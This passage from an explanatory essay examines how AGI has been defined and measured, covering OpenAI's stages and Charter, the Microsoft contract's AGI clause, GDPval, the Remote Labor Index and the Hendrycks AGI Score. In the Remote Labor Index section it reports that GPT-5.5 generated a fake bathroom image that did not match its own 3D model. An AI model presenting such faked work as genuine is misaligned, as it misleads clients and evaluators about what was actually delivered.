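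Even people who agree that the agents worked unaided could disagree about whether one success is enough. OpenAI tried its system on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one. The staff took agents off the other problems, so this isn't a fair measure of the system's success rate. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The scale doesn't specify how often an Innovator must succeed, at what price, or whether a theorem, which nobody can patent, counts as an invention.

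The mathematical question was much easier to settle because the Clay Institute had published four exact statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one would resolve the problem. OpenAI's system proved C and D. Two people can agree on what the system proved and still disagree about whether it is an Innovator.

### Whether the stages come in order

OpenAI's five stages describe different uses of AI, so a system could reach a later stage and miss an earlier one, even though the numbering suggests that each stage is more advanced than the last and that AI will reach them in order. For example, a human personal assistant can spend a week arranging a conference without being able to solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate. Many grocery shops and taxi companies do the work of an organisation without inventing anything or employing anyone who has a doctorate.

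Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told the 2024 conference that reasoning models would make agents possible because they could break hard problems into simpler ones and act on them. This makes it plausible that Reasoners would come before capable Agents. It's less clear why Agents should come before Innovators, since a system could have an original idea in a single answer.

The systems of 2026 support the objection, though less clearly than it first appears. The Navier–Stokes agents ran code, read stored web pages and exchanged messages over several days, which is enough for stage 3 on some readings. But mathematics suits this way of working unusually well, because the problem is fully stated at the start and a computer can check the answer. In a long office project, the client may change the brief halfway through, and a mistake in an early spreadsheet may go unnoticed until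 someone relies on it. OpenAI's demonstrations at the release of GPT-6 Astra included formatting a legal contract and drafting a tax return, which are much shorter jobs. Axios cautioned that it was still unclear how well the model would do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

A system that can prove a famous theorem but can't be trusted with a week of office work would be an Innovator (stage 4) but not an Agent (stage 3) in the fuller sense. It is at stage 4 if only the highest stage it passes counts, but at stage 2 if it must also pass every earlier stage. OpenAI hasn't said which rule applies, so people who agree on what the system can do could still place it two stages apart.

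### A product plan

The best reply to these objections is that OpenAI didn't design the stages as a measurement scale. "Chatbots" and "Agents" are names for kinds of product, and the company planned to show the list to investors. The stages may simply be in the order in which OpenAI expected to build them. A plan of that kind can be useful without exact boundaries, and building the products in a different order would be a change of plan rather than a conceptual mistake.

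Altman's explanation partly supports this reply. In a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said OpenAI hoped the scale would give "more specific grounding on where we are" rather than settle whether something was AGI. But showing where a company is requires at least rough measurement. When Altman said that OpenAI had "clearly" reached stage 2, he was reporting a result that outsiders had no way to check. Treating the scale as a plan excuses its vague wording, but it also means that the scale can't support a public claim that a system has reached a stage.

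### AGI and the six choices

The scale also doesn't identify any stage as AGI. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether AGI was stage 4, stage 5 or a future stage 6. Altman's comments narrow it down only a little. He told the 2024 conference that most people there probably wouldn't consider stage 3 to be AGI, "though maybe some of you would", and that speeding up scientific discovery was a very important part of AGI for him. A few months later he told Bloomberg that, for each of the five stages, you could find people who would call it AGI.

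The charter's definition of AGI, based on economically valuable work, doesn't match any of the stages either. A system might outperform individual people at most jobs before thousands of copies of it could run a company together. Another system might run a small translation agency while being useless at most other work. Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI therefore doesn't imply that it had reached any particular stage.

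Compared with Google DeepMind's grid, the scale fixes even less.

| Choice | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A broad kind of activity for each stage | Which conversations, problems, actions, inventions and organisations count |
| Comparison group | People with doctorates for stage 2, an organisation for stage 5 | The field of the doctorate, the size of the organisation, and any group for the other stages |
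| Pass mark | Several days of action for stage 3, in Bloomberg's description | Quality, reliability and cost |
| Combination rule | The stages have an order | Whether a system must pass all the earlier ones |
| Test setup | The people in the stage 2 comparison have no tools | The system's tools, the help it gets from people, and whether unreleased models count |
| Judge | Nothing | Who decides, on what evidence and by when |

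In practice, OpenAI's executives have judged which stage the company has reached, and they have an interest in the result. Goldman suggested that being close to stage 2 in July 2024 was convenient for OpenAI because it showed that the company was neither falling behind nor leaping ahead unnecessarily.

OpenAI could settle many of the open choices without changing its aims. For the Agents stage, it could publish a set of office projects that each take a skilled person several days, state what share a system must complete without help, and ask paying clients to judge the work without knowing whether a person or a system did it. People could still object that the projects were badly chosen, but they could agree on whether a system had passed.

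## The OpenAI Charter and the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition came six years before the five stages. In 2019 the company agreed with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, that Microsoft's rights to its technology would end once AGI was reached. For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on what the definition meant.

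### The Charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much human help a system may have. Suppose a program does a company's bookkeeping, but a bookkeeper spends an hour a week checking its entries. The program has replaced most of the labour, yet would fail a test that allowed no help. Autonomy can also depend on the law. If an accountant has to sign the accounts, the program can't do the whole job alone, however good it is.

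"Humans" could mean the average worker in an occupation, the best one, or people in general. Morris and colleagues matched the Charter's definition to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter contains no percentile. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A hotel printing menus might consider a program better than a professional translator if its translations were slightly worse but a thousandth of the price, while a poetry publisher would not.

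It's also unclear which work is "economically valuable". A nanny earns a wage for looking after children, but parents earn nothing for doing the same work. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, though people often read it as if it did. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a person or better, which leaves out physical work and counts matching a person as enough. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work or autonomy.

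The OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify the unit for measuring "most". In a town with 100 full-time workers in five occupations, a system that outperforms the workers in three of the occupations does better than humans in most occupations, but those occupations may employ fewer than half of the workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the system outperform them? |
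|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Bookkeepers | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Call-centre agents | 30 | $30,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Lawyers | 15 | $120,000 | $1,800,000 | No |
| Builders | 40 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | No |

The system passes if "most" refers to occupations, because it outperforms humans in 60% of them. It fails if "most" refers to hours, since those three occupations account for 45% of the hours worked. It also fails if "most" refers to wages, since they account for $1.6 million of the $5.4 million total, or about 30%. If only cognitive work counts, the builders are excluded and the system's share rises to 75% of hours and 47% of wages, so it passes by hours but still fails by wages.

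Counting tasks instead of whole occupations changes the result again. If the system is better than the lawyers at drafting contracts, and drafting takes up half their time, half of their pay counts toward the system's share of wages. That share, still excluding the builders, rises from 47% to 74%.

AI use also changes wages. Suppose the town's firms start using the system to answer calls, and call-centre agents' total pay falls from $900,000 to $300,000. Without the contract drafting, the system's share of non-physical wages drops from 47% to 36%, so it measures as further from AGI because firms adopted it. A definition based on wages would need to use pay from a fixed year.

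The Charter ties one safety commitment to this definition. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying that trigger means forecasting an event that people can define in all the ways above. A rough forecast may be good enough for a promise meant to take effect early. But OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, so a rival would find it hard to hold the company to the promise.

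### How Microsoft's rights came to depend on AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and supplied it with computing power. In return, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract became public during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

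This is the Charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". A company's separate programs for translation, bookkeeping and answering calls might together satisfy the Charter, but the contract seems to require one system that does all of that work.

OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", according to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024). The Information, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

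The AGI clause became more serious as the technology improved. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Microsoft could therefore lose access to future models if OpenAI declared AGI, and could not use the same research to build a replacement.

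### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that "have the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

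OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, so the figure came from what it might owe them, not from an estimate of what a human-level AI would earn. The test probably served to protect the investors, which is a sensible purpose for a contract but has little to do with intelligence. OpenAI couldn't cut off Microsoft's access to its technology until that technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full.

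The figure could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. A footnote showed the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it within four years. If the AGI test followed the same formula, its threshold would have roughly doubled too.

Accounts differ on how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an additional requirement, so a system that outperformed people but earned little would not be AGI. Ticong describes it as an alternative, so Microsoft could lose access to later models once a system was hugely profitable, even if people still did most work better. The words "only when" in The Information's report support the first reading.

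Auditors can fairly easily check whether a company has already earned $100 billion in profit. But OpenAI was making a loss and, as The Decoder notes, didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it then earned $20 billion a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2033, three years after Microsoft's access was due to run out. A test of profits already earned would therefore probably never have affected Microsoft.

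A system could have the "ability to generate" that sum much sooner, but judging whether it does requires a forecast. Suppose OpenAI built a system that discovered promising drugs. Its board might project profits of $150 billion over ten years, while Microsoft projected $60 billion because it expected rivals to have similar systems within a year. The two companies could agree on everything the system had done so far and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

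### Profit and generality

A serious objection to defining AGI by profit alone is that a product can be very profitable without being generally intelligent. Apple has earned far more than $100 billion from the iPhone, and a narrow AI product, such as one that chooses which adverts people see, could be just as profitable. The objection matters less if a system must also outperform people at most work, but the test then has all the problems of that definition.

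A profit test can also miss a system that is general. If four companies release equally capable systems at about the same time, competition may push prices down to little more than the cost of running them. Customers would gain a lot and the companies would earn little, because profit depends on how much of a product's value the seller keeps. Legal obstacles and slow adoption can also limit profit, and these obstacles led Morris and colleagues to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment.

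Economic value still has advantages as a measure of AGI. Most people outside AI companies care more about how AI will affect their work and prices than about whether it can solve puzzles. Economic value is also hard to fake for long. A developer can train a model on exam questions, but a client who keeps finding mistakes in the accounts will stop paying. Prices partly replace a pass mark and a rule for combining scores, because customers pay less for unreliable results and more for the tasks that matter to them. Tests that score samples of paid work are designed to keep some of these advantages without waiting for years of sales.

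Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested a much broader measure. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, he called 10% growth in the world economy the real benchmark of success. The iPhone wouldn't meet this measure, since no single product has come close to causing such growth. But a figure for the whole economy doesn't show which system has qualified, and statisticians would publish it long after the system's release.

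### The expert panel

OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. Under it, OpenAI would still declare when AGI had been reached, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration.

Verifying AGI would now have fewer consequences than before. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models released after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, as well as its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already ended in 2030. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20%, so OpenAI had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. Taking the final decision away from OpenAI's board was a clear improvement.

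The announcement didn't identify the panel's members or who would choose them, and it gave no criteria, voting rule or deadline. An AGI panel could have ended the argument between the two companies without making the definition decidable, because no evidence would have compelled a second panel to agree with the first.

| Choice | 2019 contract | Reported profit test | October 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
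| Tasks | "Most economically valuable work", with no list | Anything profitable | Not disclosed |
| Comparison group | "Humans" | None | Not disclosed |
| Pass mark | Outperforming them | Ability to generate about $100 billion | Not disclosed |
| Combination rule | "Most", with no unit | Total profit | Not disclosed |
| Test setup | One "highly autonomous" system | OpenAI's systems together, with no stated limit on human help | Not disclosed |
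| Judge | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies |

Reuters compares the clause with contracts in industries that have learned to avoid such disputes. Catastrophe bonds pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what their agreement covered. These bonds have since moved towards triggers that are easier to observe, like the wind speed at a named place. When one company buys another for an experimental drug, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

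The expert panel in OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft could have worked much like a drug regulator if the companies had published the tests it would use. Drug approval also rests on expert judgement, but a drug company can find out beforehand what kinds of trial the regulator expects and what the trials need to show.

The October agreement contained one measurable limit. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to thresholds for computing power. Engineers can calculate from a model's records how much computing power was used to train it, so the companies could settle a dispute about the amount. However, computing power is a poor measure of AGI, because a developer can use a great deal of it to train a bad model.

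In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Outsiders couldn't tell exactly what that definition was. GeekWire reports that the October agreement had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. If the definition still referred to the maximum profits due to early investors, Microsoft, the largest of them, no longer had a maximum.

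According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it no longer expected a single transforming moment and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, AGI would have no obvious beginning, although the contract required a date for it.

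### Dates and a cap

OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April 2026. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, it would reach that cap after $190 billion in sales.

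Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, as did Directions on Microsoft (2026), which covers the company for its customers. The announcement's wording strongly supports that reading for the payments. The evidence that AGI no longer matters for the panel or for Microsoft's access to research methods is weaker, because the announcement mentions neither.

The new terms avoid almost all of the six choices because they depend on the end of 2030 and the total payments. Neither requires a list of tasks or a comparison group to verify.

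The companies had commercial reasons for the change, so it does not on its own show that they had tried to define AGI precisely enough for a contract and failed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resold. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it good reason to want predictable costs, even if its contracts defined every term exactly. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever formally declared AGI, so the panel was probably never used. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but the payments continued.

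Investors had not entirely given up on AGI as a trigger either. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the investment might depend on either an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. The public filing redacts the milestone. GeekWire took Altman's comment that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" as a sign that the milestone wasn't AGI, but the comment doesn't rule out AGI, because a deal that pays out at AGI doesn't stop there. Whatever the milestone is, Amazon's commitment has a fixed end date of 31 December 2028.

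The safest conclusion is that OpenAI and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake and plenty of expert advice, came to prefer terms that didn't require anyone to recognise AGI. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, his statement didn't change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

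## Tests of paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The $100 billion test in OpenAI's contract could be settled only by years of sales or by a forecast. A quicker way to find out whether an AI system can do economically valuable work is to give it jobs that professionals have already done, with the same instructions and files, and ask people who know the trade to compare the results. Two teams published tests of this kind in October 2025. The scores differ so much that Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, presented them as a disagreement about how much remote work AI can automate.

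### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product (GDP). They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector where computer work made up at least 60% of tasks, they picked those with the highest total wages. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

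The list includes some workers who don't obviously have desk jobs, such as concierges and police supervisors, but GDPval covers only the part of their work that produces a file. A concierge's task could be to write an itinerary, but not to calm an angry guest.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, with at least 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to turn a price list into a quotation for a client. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

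To score a model, the team shows the request to another expert in the same occupation, along with two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and the Grok model's work occasionally included the name "Grok". For the published results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

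The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert ranked the model's work above the professional's (a win) or level with it (a tie). A score of 50% therefore means equality with professionals only if there are no ties. If two equally good accountants tie in 20% of comparisons and each wins 40%, each scores 60%. With the same share of ties, a model that scored 50% would win 30% of comparisons and lose 50%.

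The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 from the AI company Anthropic, scored 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, so experts preferred the professional's work in about 15% of comparisons.

OpenAI's later announcements have no comparable figure. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The results are Elo ratings, which are used in chess to show how likely one player is to beat another. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, so on the usual Elo scale it would win about four in five comparisons. Brand and Burnham point out that the original GDPval-AA used an AI judge and left out the professionals' work,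 so its ratings couldn't show how often a model matched a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no GDPval score in its results tables, though Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of the test.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole freelance projects. The team, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, recruited freelancers on the platform Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. The team took another 33 projects from work it found online. Each of the 240 projects in the final set includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, took a freelancer 60 hours. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633,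 but a few large projects raise those averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

Three evaluators read each project's brief and compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's. The system passes if a majority judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the system passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

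In the first round, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

The rate has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also ranked Fable 5 first in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Clark (2026) reported an earlier figure of 16.1% in *Import AI 464* that month, but it came from an incomplete run. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls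 had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, against 71% for GDPval's experts. The higher rate doesn't show that their evaluators were better judges, because agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement will be better evidence of sound judgment as more of the work comes close to passing, and Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the work gets more complex.

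People still judge this work better than AI systems do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall rate for older models was about right. The judge then put GPT-5.5's rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its own 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI systems are still weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't establish that a system has reached a fixed threshold.

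### Why one model can score 84.9% and 6.3%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Limited resources are unlikely to explain much of the gap. For each freelance project, GPT-5.5 had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts, but it had to work in Linux, without Photoshop and some other programs that designers rely on.

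The kind of file the client wants probably matters most. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually require a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The Remote Labor Index has more animation, product design, architecture and audio, partly because the team needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer. AI systems are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. The few projects that systems completed in 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. They included written reports and code for interactive charts, although they also included logos and sound effects.

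The amount of context explains less of the difference in results between the two tests than one might expect, because both teams give the system everything it needs at the start and neither lets it ask the client a question. This makes both tests easier than an ordinary office job, where finding out what the boss wants can take time. Models did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context.

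The two pass marks sound similar but can give different results for the same work. Suppose a client asks for a report on five competitors, and a model writes a clear, attractive report on only four. A GDPval expert might prefer it to a professional's dull report on all five. A Remote Labor Index evaluator would probably reject it because it doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work. The choice of measure can make a large difference. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a similar test of professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%.

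### Longer projects and compounding errors

If one flaw is enough to sink a project, a longer project gives a system more chances to fail. Imagine a one-minute animated advert for a bakery that takes ten steps, from writing the script to exporting the video. A system has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the baker will reject the advert if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

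0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The system gets 95% of the steps right but completes only about 60% of ten-step adverts, 36% of those with 20 steps and 21% of those with 30. To complete 95% of the ten-step adverts, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The analyst firm Signal65 measured a milder case in office work, where a model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished about 90% of five-step workflows. Compounding the single-job failure rate over five steps would alone give 93%, but the workflows also included extra steps for finding information.

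The calculation assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If the system checks its work and fixes half its errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the chance of finishing the advert rises to 78%. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic agent improved results on the Remote Labor Index, as one would expect if many errors were fixable.

GPT-5.5 probably didn't do badly on the freelance projects because they were longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The evaluation organisation METR summarises a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that this works in fields such as coding. But METR (2026) tests software tasks, while freelance work is much more varied. Current systems make mistakes transcribing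 a tune that a skilled musician can transcribe quickly, yet they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

This suggests that the automation rate would be about as low on shorter projects of the same kind. It doesn't refute the arithmetic, because hours of human work are a poor measure of how many steps there are at which a system might fail.

### Suleyman's million-dollar test

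In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a much simpler economic test called the "Modern Turing Test". A system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million.

The result of this test is easy to check from a bank statement once the organisers have set a deadline and decided how much human help to allow. The test also requires the system to make a long chain of practical decisions without a professional to write it a clear brief. But it is narrow, because a system could pass by being very good at selling phone cases online, even if it couldn't draft a contract or plan a lesson. Morris and colleagues also considered it narrower than the Charter's definition, and saw a risk in giving a system profit as its only goal.

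A system could also pass the test by luck. In a fair game of chance, a gambler who stakes $100,000 on a single bet that pays out $1 million has a 10% chance of winning. If 20 developers each entered a system that only placed this bet, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed. The organisers could require three successes in a row, which would cut a gambler's chance to one in a thousand. But a system with real business skill that succeeded 70% of the time would then fail the full test about two times in three.

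### The three tests and the six choices

| Choice | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Suleyman's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories | Making money |
| Comparison group | The professional who did each task | The freelancer who did each project | None |
| Pass mark | A win or tie in each comparison, but no overall mark | Work a reasonable client would accept, but no overall mark | $1 million |
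| Combination rule | Share of comparisons | Share of projects | None needed |
| Test setup | Full instructions, with tools that vary by model | Full instructions, 24 hours and a fixed budget | Open until the organisers limit human help |
| Judge | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Evaluators working with Scale AI | A bank statement |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index specify far more than any earlier definition based on economic value. People who disagree about AGI would still have to accept that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in the July 2026 test. OpenAI has an interest in GDPval's results, but its first GDPval report ranked a rival's model highest, which is some evidence that the grading was fair.

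Even if everyone wanted an overall mark for human-level work, setting it would need care. Each comparison is with one person's work, so a second professional wouldn't score 100% either. The testers could find the human-level score by having other professionals redo the same tasks and grading their work in the same way.

### What score would satisfy the Charter

Neither team names a score that would count as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as a limited first selection of knowledge work. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a system with a perfect score on their test might still do worse than people at work they left out, such as tutoring and managing a team. They do think a system that could automate all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills.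 But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that tracks AGI and the automation of remote labour as separate milestones.

Readers can choose their own threshold, and the obvious one for "most" is more than half. On GDPval, the top model of February 2026 won 60% of comparisons and lost 26%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system has reached less than a third of that threshold. An optimist and a sceptic could each cite a careful test of paid work, but both would be overstating what it shows.

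GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which its team calculated total wages, and it excludes physical work and conversations with other people. If the kind of work it tests made up 30% of all paid work, a system that beat professionals at all of it would still have to outperform people at more than two-sevenths of the rest to pass half of the total.

A system's score also depends on whether it is measured in projects or money. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because it succeeded at projects that paid less than average.

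The Charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but in both tests a person has already worked out what needs doing and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham expect that even systems with very high scores would change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Burnell and colleagues treat such tests as a way to predict economic effects, alongside cognitive tests that help explain why a system fails.

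The scores are also unlikely to jump suddenly in a way that would make the choice of pass mark obvious. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. The more than 60,000 evaluations showed that AI had mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once. If other paid work follows the same pattern, a pass mark of 50%, 80% or 95% would be a convention, and people would need to agree on it before they saw the results.

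## The AGI Score based on human intelligence tests

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of an AGI Score, and count a system that scores 100% as AGI. They set this pass mark before any system had come close to it, which makes it more convincing than one set later.

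The Center for AI Safety worked on both this project and the Remote Labor Index, but the two measure different things. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and they don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. They also define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can do all AI research by itself.

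### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

Suppose 1,000 people take six tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, reading, mazes, rotated shapes and folded paper. If people with large vocabularies usually do well at general knowledge but only slightly better than average at mazes, a statistician can explain most of the results with two underlying abilities, verbal and visual. If people with strong verbal ability also tend to have fairly strong visual ability, a general factor, known as *g*, can explain that correlation.

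The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering which name goes with which face, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "the most empirically validated model of human cognition", though they refer readers to psychologists who dispute parts of it. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some extent.

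The list of abilities is harder to manipulate because psychologists had mapped them in people long before the dispute about AGI, so nobody can accuse an AI company of choosing the ten to suit its own system. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for breadth, partly because nobody can drop an ability after a system fails at it without openly revising the list. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to decide how to adapt the theory to machines. For example, their "speed" combines three of the theory's broad abilities, which together count for as much as mathematics.

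### The published scores

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Multiply 2,405 by 61 | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
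| Working memory | Pick out the three nonsense words in a list of four and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "snud" and "snit" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
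| Speed | Close every tab in a browser window, one at a time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 scores 5% for working memory and 58% overall. The detailed marks for working memory add up to 4%, which makes the total 57%. The December 2025 version gives the overall score as 58% in its abstract and 57% in its discussion.

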